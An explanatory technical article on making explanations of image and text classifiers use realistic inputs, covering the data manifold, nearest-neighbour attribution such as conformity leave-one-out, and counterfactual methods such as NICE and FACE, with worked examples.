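# Keeping explanations on the data manifold with nearest neighbours and encoder-decoder models, and why this is easier for images than for text

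## Explanations, the data manifold and unrealistic inputs

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and returns a score for each of several classes. Most classifiers of images and text are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular input got its score. Many explanation methods therefore leave the trained classifier unchanged, alter the input and record how the score changes. However, the altered input may resemble nothing in the data. If a grey square covers the dog's head in a photograph, for example, the score may depend more on the square than on the dog. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to use only realistic inputs, either by looking up real examples or by generating plausible ones with a learned model.

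### How explanations probe a classifier

An attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a table column, a word) a number for its contribution to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the attribution for a classifier f and an input x with d features as a vector of d numbers that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the features.

One way to get these numbers is to remove a feature and see how the score changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods are based on this idea. They include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores on altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. A classifier with a fixed number of inputs cannot accept a blank, so "removing" a feature usually means replacing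 it with something else. Some methods use zeros and some blur the region. The usual version of SHAP copies in values from other data points, regardless of the values of the remaining features. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, illustrate the result with a handwritten digit that keeps some of its pixels and has the rest replaced with values from elsewhere in the dataset, which produces a highly unrealistic image.

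The alternative is to draw the replacement from the conditional distribution of the missing features given the features that remain. Covert and colleagues argue that only this choice is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Copying values without regard to the remaining features gives the same answer only when the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, and neither are a person's income and tax bill.

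The gradient is a second source of attributions. Its components are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which measures how fast the score changes as feature i changes and the others stay fixed. Gradients have the same problem, even though computing them doesn't alter the input, because they depend on the classifier's slope in every direction of the input space, including directions in which real data never vary.

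A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that receives a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a point by computer, one fixes a target score y′ and looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

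where d measures the distance from the original input, and one raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. On images this search tends to go wrong. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, show a portrait that a classifier labels "not blond". Following the gradient turns the label into "blond" with about 99% confidence, yet the hair has not changed, and the difference between the two pictures looks like unstructured noise. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. It satisfies the formula and explains nothing about hair.

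### The data manifold

A greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and almost every point in that space is noise. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a standard test set of 698 such images of a face sculpture. The camera moved in two ways and the lighting in one, so three numbers should be enough to specify any picture in the set. The pictures then lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space.

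Such a sheet is the data manifold, the low-dimensional set within the space of all possible inputs near which real data lie. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, define a k-dimensional manifold as a subset that locally resembles ordinary k-dimensional space. Its tangent space at a point x consists of the directions v for which x + v, for a small v, stays close to the manifold. For the sculpture, one tangent direction is the change in pixels when the lamp shifts slightly. Brightening a single pixel changes the image in a direction that points almost entirely off the sheet. An input is on-manifold if the data distribution could have produced it, or something close to it, and off-manifold otherwise.

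Frye and colleagues point out that if k hidden quantities generate n features with little noise, the features must satisfy n − k equations. An input that breaks any of these equations leaves the data manifold. For the sculpture, there are 4,093 equations, and the input can move in only three directions without breaking any of them.

The manifold hypothesis, taken strictly, is probably false for most datasets. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that real data usually branch and vary in dimension, which a manifold cannot do, and accepts only the weaker claim that data are low-dimensional. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and colleagues that common image datasets lie on several disconnected manifolds, roughly one per class. If so, a counterfactual that moves an input from one class to another has to cross a gap that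 contains no data.

The manifold's dimension is also hard to measure. Eight estimators gave values between 3.5 and 25.7 for the sculpture images, although six of them gave less than 6. Assuming only that the data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold rules out very little. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite table of distances fits on some smooth two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion, if the surface can be as contorted as necessary. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires limits on the manifold's bending and volume. Explanation methods can rely on a weaker assumption, that a few directions around a typical input lead to other realistic inputs and most do not.

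### Why training leaves the rest open

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its errors on the training examples are small, an objective that doesn't involve inputs far from those examples. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that training determines the classifier only in directions along the manifold. Many functions fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere, and which one training produces depends on the architecture, the details of the training procedure and the random numbers used to start it.

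A network's random starting weights can have a large influence on its gradient. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) studies two-layer networks whose training data lie on a flat subspace. The part of the gradient that points off this subspace barely changes during training. Two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights therefore end up with nearly unrelated off-subspace gradients. The cosine of the angle between them shrinks like 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of off-subspace dimensions. The proof covers only this simplified setting, but it gives a reason to distrust raw gradients, since part of them may be noise left over from initialization.

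A developer can also abuse this freedom by changing a classifier's behaviour off the data manifold until a standard attribution no longer shows that the classifier depends on a person's sex.

### Two classifiers that agree on all the data

Put two thermometers side by side in one room and suppose that their readings x₁ and x₂ always match. Every data point then lies on the line x₁ = x₂, a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional input space. Take two classifiers with the scores

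f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂.

At any data point (t, t), the first gives t and the second gives 2t − t = t. They have the same training and test error, and no amount of extra data from this room will distinguish them.

The gradients of f and g are (1, 0) and (2, −1). Read as attributions, these mean that the second thermometer has no effect on f, while a higher reading on it is evidence against heat in g. Projecting each gradient onto the tangent space keeps only the part that lies along the data. The tangent space here is the single direction u = (1, 1)/√2, and the projection of a vector v onto it is (v·u)u. For f, v·u = 1/√2, and for g, v·u = (2 − 1)/√2 = 1/√2, so both projections are (0.5, 0.5). The difference between the original gradients, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the line, so they disagree only off the manifold.

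The difference g − f = x₁ − x₂ is zero on every data point, so adding any multiple of it to f doesn't change any prediction on real data. The score x₁ + λ(x₁ − x₂) has the gradient (1 + λ, −λ), so λ = −1 attributes the score entirely to the second thermometer, and λ = 1000 produces the attribution (1001, −1000).

Removing features raises the same difficulty. At the point (3, 3), replacing the second reading with 0 leaves f at 3 but raises g to 6. If the replacement is instead drawn from the conditional distribution given x₁ = 3, it can only be x₂ = 3, so neither score changes. But removing x₁ alone in this way also changes neither score, because the other thermometer's reading determines its value. Realistic replacement makes redundant features look useless when they are removed one at a time, so a method has to remove them in groups as well.

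Suppose an alarm goes off when the score reaches 4, and we want a counterfactual for (3, 3). The nearest point that sets off the alarm is (4, 3) for f and (3.4, 2.8) for g, but the thermometers would produce neither pair. If the search has to stay on the line, the counterfactual is (4, 4) for both classifiers.

In one sense, the projection throws away something true. The gradient (2, −1) correctly describes g, and if the second thermometer breaks and reads 0, g's score doubles while f's stays the same. An engineer would want to know that beforehand. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, acknowledge that LIME and the common sampling version of SHAP serve this other aim of describing the classifier over the whole input space, but they consider it of limited practical use and call an attribution valid only if the data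 distribution supports it. That seems too dismissive where sensors fail or people tamper with inputs. Their view is more convincing for the more common question of why an ordinary input got its score, because an explanation that differs between f and g depends on events that never occur in the data.

### Looking up real examples, or encoding and decoding

The simplest way to get a realistic input is to use a real one. A nearest neighbour is the stored example closest to a given input under a chosen distance, and it is on-manifold because it came from the data. Li and Ting mention two methods, MAPLE and SLISE, that select neighbours from the dataset instead of generating artificial points as LIME does. In the thermometer room, if the stored examples are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (5, 5), the nearest one that sets off the alarm is (5, 5). This overshoots the true threshold because there is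 no example at (4, 4). The approach needs plenty of data near the input and a distance that reflects meaningful similarity.

The other family of methods learns the manifold. An encoder E maps an input x to a short vector z, and a decoder D maps z back to an input. The short vectors form the latent space. An autoencoder is an encoder-decoder pair trained to minimise the average reconstruction error ‖D(E(x)) − x‖². Since z has fewer numbers than x, the pair can reconstruct inputs well only by keeping what varies in the data and discarding what the manifold already fixes. For the thermometers, E(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and D(z) = (z, z) reconstruct every data point exactly, while the off-manifold point (4, 3) comes back as (3.5, 3.5). An explanation method can now vary z instead of x. Both f(D(z)) and g(D(z)) equal z, so the two classifiers are the same function of z. Dombrowski and colleagues note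 that the decoder's outputs coincide with the manifold only if training is perfect and the latent space has the same dimension as the data, and that anything short of this loses information.

An ordinary autoencoder has another weakness. Its training says nothing about vectors z that lie between the encodings of real examples, and these may decode to rubbish. A variational autoencoder (VAE) deals with this by making the encoding random. For each input, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the decoder has to reconstruct the input from a random draw. Training minimises

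reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for x, N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first departs from the second. The randomness forces nearby vectors to decode to similar inputs, and the penalty pulls all the encodings together around the origin. Vectors drawn from the standard Gaussian should then decode to realistic data.

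Bordt and colleagues used a VAE to create a dataset whose manifold is known. They trained it on handwritten digits, with 10 latent numbers for images of 1,024 pixels, then used the decoder to generate new digits and computed the tangent space at each from the decoder's derivatives. They also warn that the best image generators need latent spaces almost as large as the input. Nearly every direction then counts as tangent, so the distinction between on and off the manifold means little.

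### Pixels and words

Methods that use gradients, tangent directions or movements through a latent space rely on a small step from one input leading to another valid input. This works for images because the brightness of a pixel is a continuous variable, which can take any value in a range. A discrete variable has a fixed list of values with nothing in between. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* reports a search that treated a discrete variable as continuous. The dataset of law students coded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced counterfactuals with values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. The remedy was to run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keep the closer result. This is practical for one column with two values, but a text of 500 words with a vocabulary of V words would need V⁵⁰⁰ runs.

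Neural networks represent each word or word piece as a vector of continuous values, called a token embedding. Melamed and Caruana's film-review classifier uses 64 numbers for each of 500 words, or 32,000 in all, and one can compute the gradient with respect to these numbers. But the vocabulary occupies only isolated points in the 64-dimensional space, so a small step along the gradient from "poor" produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

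Generative models can also be applied to discrete data. Frye and colleagues used one on census records, where a column such as sex is as discrete as any word. Melamed and Caruana include this work in a group of methods, several of which rely on generative models, that they describe as fit for "images or continuous data only", which is too strong as a general rule. Looking up a neighbour requires a distance between texts that reflects how the classifier treats them, but no small steps. The classifier's own internal vectors can supply such a distance.

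## Measuring a word's importance by the training examples that support the prediction

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers for the input, called a representation. Two film reviews with few words in common can have similar representations if the network treats them alike. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) used similarity between representations to check an image classifier's predictions against its training data. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) extended the check to text and used it for attribution. They define a word as important if removing it reduces the prediction's support among the training examples.

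### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Most classifiers end in a softmax, a formula that turns the class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of these, which people usually read as the network's confidence, is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Networks can assign high confidence to images of pure noise, and Papernot and McDaniel point out that an adversarial example often gets more confidence for the wrong class than the original image got for the right one.

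Deep k-Nearest Neighbors keeps the trained network and changes only how it arrives at a prediction:

1. Run every training example through the network and store the vector that each layer computes, together with the example's label.
2. Run the test input through the network and record its vector at each layer.
3. At each layer, find the k stored vectors closest to the test input's vector. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and compared vectors by the angle between them.
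4. For each candidate class, count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is a different class.

The count in the last step is the nonconformity α(x, y) of the input x with the class y. A network with L layers yields Lk neighbours in total, and a training example counts again at every layer where it is among the nearest. Conformity is the share of neighbours that belong to the class:

c(y | x) = 1 − α(x, y) / (Lk).

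For their own predictions, Papernot and McDaniel added a calibration step. They computed α for 750 or 850 held-out images with known labels. For each candidate class of a new image, they took the fraction of held-out images whose α was at least as large as the new image's. They predicted the class with the largest fraction and called that fraction the prediction's credibility. A credibility of 0.03 means 3% of the held-out images had as little support for their true label.

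They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's. Credibility was below 10% on geometrically transformed images and on images from classes absent from the training data, while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%.

### Conformity leave-one-out

In a text, one can remove a feature simply by deleting a word. If f(y | x) is the confidence in the predicted class y for the sentence x, and x₋ᵢ is the sentence without its i-th word, the importance of that word is

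g(wᵢ | x, y) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ).

Wallace and colleagues call this confidence leave-one-out. Their own method, conformity leave-one-out, uses the same formula with conformity in place of confidence:

g(wᵢ | x, y) = c(y | x) − c(y | x₋ᵢ).

They also changed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. They label each stored example with the network's predicted class instead of its true class, use an exact search instead of an approximate one, and do not calibrate the scores, because doing so did not improve the explanations.

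In this example, a five-layer network with k = 75 classifies the review "The acting is superb" as positive. The counts below are invented.

| Positive neighbours out of 75 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Total out of 375 | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 60 | 66 | 71 | 74 | 74 | 345 | 0.920 |
| Without "superb" | 41 | 38 | 30 | 22 | 19 | 150 | 0.400 |
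| Without "acting" | 58 | 64 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 336 | 0.896 |

The importance of "superb" is 0.920 − 0.400 = 0.520, and that of "acting" is 0.024. If deleting "The" or "is" changes nothing, the total for the sentence is 0.544. To draw a heat map, Wallace and colleagues divide each word's importance by this total, which gives "superb" 96% and "acting" 4%. They count a word as highlighted if it has at least 5%, so only "superb" qualifies.

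Suppose the softmax confidence is 0.99 for the full sentence, 0.93 without "superb" and 0.97 without "acting". The drops are 0.06 and 0.02, so "acting" gets a quarter of the total importance even though confidence remains very high without it. Conformity is less sensitive to small movements of the vectors. It can change only in steps of 1/375, and if a deletion moves the vectors slightly without changing the mix of neighbours' classes, the deleted word gets zero importance.

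### Results on text

Wallace and colleagues first checked whether replacing the softmax with nearest neighbours reduced accuracy. They used six tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of customer reviews, the topic of a question, the polarity of an opinion, whether a sentence is subjective, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They trained LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, and CNNs, which scan it for short patterns. On the first five tasks, the replacement changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points for either kind of network. On natural language inference, the LSTM scored 81.0% with neighbours and 81.2% with the softmax.

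Explanations from conformity leave-one-out were compared with those from confidence leave-one-out and a gradient method. The gradient method multiplies a word's token embedding by the gradient of the class score with respect to that embedding, which approximates the effect of deleting the word. The film-review sentences in the test set have 20.23 words on average, of which conformity leave-one-out highlighted 3.65, confidence leave-one-out 5.79 and the gradient method 5.32. Fewer highlights are easier to read, but a low count is weak evidence that a method highlights the right words, because highlighting one random word per sentence would give an even lower count.

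A more targeted test used the word "terribly", which is negative in most contexts but only adds emphasis in "terribly charismatic". The researchers took positive sentences containing "great", changed it to "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They then used each method to rank the words in the 66 resulting sentences from most negative (rank 1) to least negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with confidence and 1.1 with the gradient.

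Wallace and colleagues conclude that the two older methods fail to account for the word's meaning in context, but the network itself may be what fails to do so. If "terribly" always lowers the network's positive score, then ranks near 1 are correct, and the conformity score hides a real flaw in the network. The experiment measures whether an explanation matches a human reader's judgment, which doesn't establish that it describes the classifier accurately.

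The third experiment used SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, where some words in the hypothesis indicate the label. Contradictions often contain "sleeping" or "nobody", so a network can do well without comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Gururangan and colleagues had already listed such words, and Wallace and colleagues compared how conformity and confidence ranked the top five for each of the three labels. Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than confidence did. The average rank of "tall" was 1.09 with conformity and 2.61 with confidence, and that of "no" was 2.53 and 5.74. Both methods always ranked the other word, "nobody", first. One heat map helps to diagnose an error in which the premise describes a man in a blue shirt and the network wrongly accepts that he "is wearing a black shirt". The word with high importance is "wearing" instead of the colour.

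This is useful for finding words to investigate, but nobody independently measured how much the network relied on each word, so the higher ranks are not necessarily more accurate. Much of the remaining evidence consists of example heat maps for the reader to judge because, as Wallace and colleagues note, the field had no standard measure of interpretability. Conformity also explains the nearest-neighbour classifier, so its scores may not apply to a deployed softmax version. That version may respond differently when a word is removed, even if its accuracy is similar.

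### The shortened sentence is still unnatural

One of the test sentences is "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful". Removing "shines" leaves "Diane Lane in unfaithful", which has no verb and hardly resembles a review. Both versions of leave-one-out feed this fragment to the network. The neighbours are real training sentences, but conformity leave-one-out only counts their labels after the network has processed the fragment. It changes the measure of support for a prediction, but the input is still unrealistic, so the off-manifold problem remains.

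A fall in conformity is therefore ambiguous. Papernot and McDaniel distinguish between uncertainty caused by a lack of similar training inputs and uncertainty caused by an unclear input. Deleting a word can cause both. Without "shines", the fragment may lose its positive neighbours because the praise is missing or because the grammar is broken, and the score is the same in either case.

An unnatural input can also keep full support, because conformity counts the classes of an input's k nearest neighbours however far away they are. In the thermometer room, suppose the stored readings run from 0 to 30 and the alarm goes off at 4. The impossible pair (20, 0) has its nearest neighbours around (10, 10), all of which set off the alarm, so conformity for "alarm" is 100%. A deep network offers some protection, since an odd input scores high only if its neighbours belong to the same class at every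 layer. The low credibility of transformed images suggests that this often works for images. Wallace and colleagues left to future work whether the same robustness carries over to explanations for text.

Another remedy is to train the network on text with gaps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts in which a special marker had replaced a random share of the words. To measure a word's importance, they replace it with the same marker and record the change in the output. A sentence with a marker in it is no more natural to a reader than "Diane Lane in unfaithful", but training has shaped how the model responds to it. This method requires a model trained this way, whereas conformity leave-one-out works on an existing classifier.

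### Requirements and redundant sentences

The method needs a vector of the same length for every text, because it can't measure the distance between vectors of different lengths. For LSTMs, Wallace and colleagues used the state after the last word. For the convolutional layer of their CNNs, they used the largest value that each pattern detector produced anywhere in the sentence. This suits tasks with one label per text, but not translation, parsing or the extraction of passages, where the number of predictions varies with the input.

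The method also needs the training data, or at least a stored vector for each example at each layer. Explaining a five-layer network's prediction for a 20-word sentence takes 21 passes through the network (the full sentence and 20 shortened versions) and 105 neighbour searches, five for each pass.

Like any method that looks up neighbours, this one needs a meaningful distance and enough examples near the input. Sample size and dimension make it harder to get enough nearby examples for text. One can partly check the distance. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) proposes measuring, for each layer of an image classifier, how often the label of the single nearest neighbour matches the network's prediction. If they rarely match, the layer arranges the data differently from the classifier's decision, so its neighbours are weak evidence about that decision.

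Even with a good distance measure, the method fails on redundant text. If a review praises a film in four separate ways, deleting any one compliment leaves three, so the neighbours remain positive and conformity hardly changes. The heat map may therefore show no important words even though the review has many. Wallace and colleagues describe this as slightly lower recall in exchange for higher precision. Confidence leave-one-out responds to smaller changes, so it misses fewer important words. The solution would be to delete words in groups, but that would mean testing many more combinations and would produce even less natural sentences.

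### Neighbours as explanations of later text models

One can also show the neighbours to the user instead of using them to score words. Wallace and colleagues tried this and found no training examples that made sense to people as explanations, either for film reviews or for SNLI, although the same approach had worked for images. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) distinguish methods that identify the training examples responsible for a prediction from methods that identify the words responsible. Conformity leave-one-out uses the examples to identify the words, but most later work on neighbours identifies only the examples.

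Larger, pretrained networks gave more readable neighbours. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) used BERT and RoBERTa, which learn from large amounts of general text before they train on a particular task. They found that the last layer alone worked best, in particular the vector at a special first position that summarises the input. In one example, the premise describes a man in a white and orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training examples were all contradictions and all mentioned colours, especially purple and black, which suggested that the network had learned to associate colours with contradiction. A LIME explanation of the same prediction also gave high weight to the colours.

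Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the network had depended on the examples they retrieved. From a training set of 1,666 SNLI examples, they removed the 10% that were most often retrieved as neighbours and retrained BERT from scratch. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. This is better evidence than a plausible heat map because they changed the training data and measured the effect, but it concerns the dataset as a whole. An example that is often retrieved may be important in general without being responsible for a particular prediction.

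Their version also weights each neighbour in proportion to exp(−dᵢ/T), where dᵢ is its distance and T is a constant, and then scales the weights to sum to 1. This favours the closest examples but doesn't show when an input is unfamiliar. If every distance grows by the same amount, the weights don't change, because the scaling cancels the extra factor.

For large language models, the main alternative to nearest neighbours is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on a test input would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then looked for the source of its harmful answers. The training example with the most similar internal representation was harmful in 97.7% of cases, whereas the best influence method ranked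 a harmful example first in 7.3%. On Mistral, another language model, the figures were 96.0% and 21.2%. Results were weaker across the 20 nearest examples, of which only about half were harmful for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral.

These experiments count a retrieved example as correct if it belongs to the same category as the test input, which is close to what a similarity search selects for. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) reports that similarity-based methods are better at recovering a training sentence from a slightly altered copy, a test with a similar bias. It also shows a weakness of several gradient-based methods, which tend to return the same few examples with large gradients whatever the test input is. Neither result establishes that the nearest example caused the prediction.

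*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) provides direct evidence that similarity and estimated influence differ. It compares 12 ways of scoring training examples on seven language models and five tasks. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on the similarity of text embeddings. The paper also tests how well one method's scores predict which of two examples another method ranks higher, where guessing is right half the time. Between methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one used word overlap and the other used text embeddings.

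They also read some of the neighbourhoods and found that the examples often shared a format or behaviour rather than a subject. Refusals of unsafe requests, for example, appeared next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. With a film review classifier, it is fairly clear what a relevant neighbour should share with the input, but with a general language model it isn't, so a user who sees the neighbours has to guess which similarity caused them to be retrieved.

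It is also hard to choose which few examples to show. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, scored selections of up to 25 examples by how well a weighted combination of their gradients reproduces the gradient for the test input. Choosing the top examples in an influence ranking often did worse than choosing at random, since the top examples tend to include outliers and near-repeats. A selection that also aimed to cover the different kinds of highly ranked examples made better use of the limited number of examples. Lists of nearest neighbours can be just as repetitive. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) found that no ranking method was best on all its tasks and that simple baselines were sometimes enough.

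Steerling-8B retrieves the training texts whose representations are most similar to that of its output. Madsen and colleagues claim only that these texts are similar to the output, not that they caused it. They calculate word importance separately, using the marker rather than the retrieved texts. Neighbours can also show what a similar input with a different prediction looks like, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether they influenced the training.

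## Using real training examples as counterfactuals

When a refused loan applicant asks what would have to change, a bank can point to a similar applicant whom its classifier accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines the nearest unlike neighbour as the closest point in the training set that receives a different prediction. This neighbour is realistic because it is a real training example. Finding it requires only a distance measure and the classifier's predictions, so the method also works for classifiers without gradients, such as collections of decision trees.

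### When the nearest example differs in too many ways

*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man weighing 80 kg has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. A man who differs only in having drunk the six units over an hour and a half is under the limit, so he is a good counterfactual. A woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal is also under the limit, but she differs in four features, and the user can't tell which of them matter.

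Keane and Smyth count a counterfactual as good if it differs from the original case in at most two features. In 20 widely used tabular datasets, they compared every pair of cases from different classes. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs met this standard, and most differed in more than four features. Exact matching counts tiny differences between decimal measurements, but few pairs were good even when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal.

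The low percentage of good pairs exaggerates the problem, though, because each case needs only one good partner. In the alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs is about 285,000, an average of more than 30 for each of the 9,291 cases. But in most of the other datasets, the percentage rounds to zero.

Keane and Smyth's remedy is to reuse the difference between two training examples instead of using a whole example as the counterfactual. They look near the input for a pair of examples that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features, then make the same change to the input. This keeps the explanation short, and *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) cites user tests in which people preferred counterfactuals with two or three changes. But a change that works for the training examples may not work for the input.

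### NICE: copying some of the neighbour's features

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, avoid this risk by moving the input step by step towards its nearest unlike neighbour. To find the neighbour, they add up the differences in all features. A numerical feature contributes |a − b| divided by the feature's range, and a category contributes 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. The search then works as follows:

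1. Find the nearest training example with a different prediction, skipping any that the classifier gets wrong.
2. List the features in which it differs from the input.
3. For each of these features, make a copy of the input that takes only that value from the neighbour, and score the copy.
4. Keep the best copy and repeat with the remaining features until the prediction changes.

The search always finds a counterfactual, because copying every feature reproduces the neighbour. One version of NICE aims for few changes, so it copies the feature that moves the classifier's score furthest towards the other class. Another divides this movement by the distance travelled. A third multiplies it by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error, to favour copies that are closer to the data manifold. As a side effect, a feature that makes both quantities worse also gets a positive reward, because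 the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Every value in the result comes from a real example, but the values may not occur together in any real example. In the thermometer room, the nearest unlike neighbour of the input (3, 3) is (5, 5). Copying only the first reading gives (5, 3), a pair the room could never produce. The version designed to make few changes stops there because this pair already sets off the alarm.

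Brughmans and colleagues measured this drawback on 40 two-class tabular datasets, using a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting). They ranked ten methods, including four versions of NICE, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The neural network results include two measures of realism, the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest training examples and the share of counterfactuals that also work on the random forest.

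| Version of NICE | Rank for few changes | Rank for closeness to the data | Also works on the other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole neighbour | 5.17 | 1.92 | 94.3% |
| Copying with the autoencoder | 3.33 | 2.76 | 81.3% |
| Copying as few features as possible | 1.42 | 3.86 | 68.3% |

With the random forest, the share that carried over fell from 80.9% for the whole neighbour to 64.4% for the version with the fewest changes. Advice that asks an applicant for fewer changes is therefore more likely to stop applying when the bank replaces its classifier.

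The closeness ranking is less informative because a training example is at distance zero from itself, so the measure favours the whole neighbour unless that match is excluded. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, nevertheless lists distance to the training data as one of the two main ways to measure a counterfactual's realism, alongside statistical tests for outliers. The 94.3% is also partly due to skipping misclassified examples. The What-If Tool, which returns the nearest unlike neighbour without this filter and with a slightly different distance, reached 85.6%.

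NICE found a counterfactual for every input, taking less than a tenth of a second on average with the neural network. Keane and Smyth's method found one for 62.7% of inputs with the neural network and 48.3% with the random forest.

### FACE: a path through the data

A counterfactual can be realistic and still be poor advice. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant whom a system tells to double their salary. People with that salary exist, but reaching it may require training first. Their method, short for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, looks for a real example that the input can reach through a chain of other real examples:

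1. Make every training example a point in a graph.
2. Connect two points if their distance is at most ε and the change between them is permissible. The user can forbid a change of sex, for example, or a fall in age.
3. Give each connection a weight that depends on its length and on how densely the data lie around it.
4. Select as possible targets the examples for which the classifier's confidence in the desired class is at least t_p. One can also require a data density of at least t_d.
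5. Find the target with the lowest total weight along the way, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a network.

The weights approximate the cost of a continuous path γ,

∫ φ(p(γ(t))) · |γ′(t)| dt,

where p is the density of the data and φ is a function that falls as density rises. Poyiadzi and colleagues use φ(z) = −log z, so a stretch through a sparse region costs more than an equally long stretch through a dense one. The true density is unknown, and they offer three ways to weight the connection between examples x and x′:

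- The kernel version uses φ(p̂(m)) · ‖x − x′‖, where m is the midpoint and p̂ is a kernel density estimate. This estimate places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps.
- The k-nearest-neighbour version connects each point to its k nearest neighbours and uses φ(k / (N · η · ‖x − x′‖ᵈ)) · ‖x − x′‖. Here N is the number of examples, d is the number of features and η is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.
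- The ε-graph version connects points at most ε apart and uses φ(εᵈ / ‖x − x′‖) · ‖x − x′‖.

The k-nearest-neighbour and ε-graph versions need no separate density estimate because short connections already indicate dense data. A ball whose radius is the length of the connection has volume η‖x − x′‖ᵈ. If it contains k of the N examples, the local density is k/N divided by this volume. Poyiadzi and colleagues omit the power d from their k-nearest-neighbour formula, but Alamgir and von Luxburg's *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) includes it.

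Alamgir and von Luxburg also show why the weights matter. If every connection has the same weight, the shortest path is the one with the fewest steps. Steps in a k-nearest-neighbour graph are longest where data are sparse, so the path detours through nearly empty regions, which an explanation should avoid. However, their theorem on choosing weights assumes that φ increases with density, so it doesn't cover −log. Dijkstra's algorithm also requires nonnegative weights, which −log guarantees only if the density values are at most 1.

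### A worked example

Suppose a bank's data contain these six people (the numbers are invented). The bank refuses A and wants a counterfactual with a confidence of at least 0.75.

| Person | Salary | Years of training | Confidence in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | £20,000 | 1 | 0.15 |
| C | £30,000 | 1 | 0.45 |
| D | £30,000 | 2 | 0.55 |
| E | £40,000 | 2 | 0.85 |
| F | £40,000 | 0 | 0.80 |

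If £10,000 counts as much as one year of training, F is at distance 2 from A and is the nearest example with a different prediction. NICE would also return F, since F differs from A only in salary. The explanation would be that A needs to earn twice as much.

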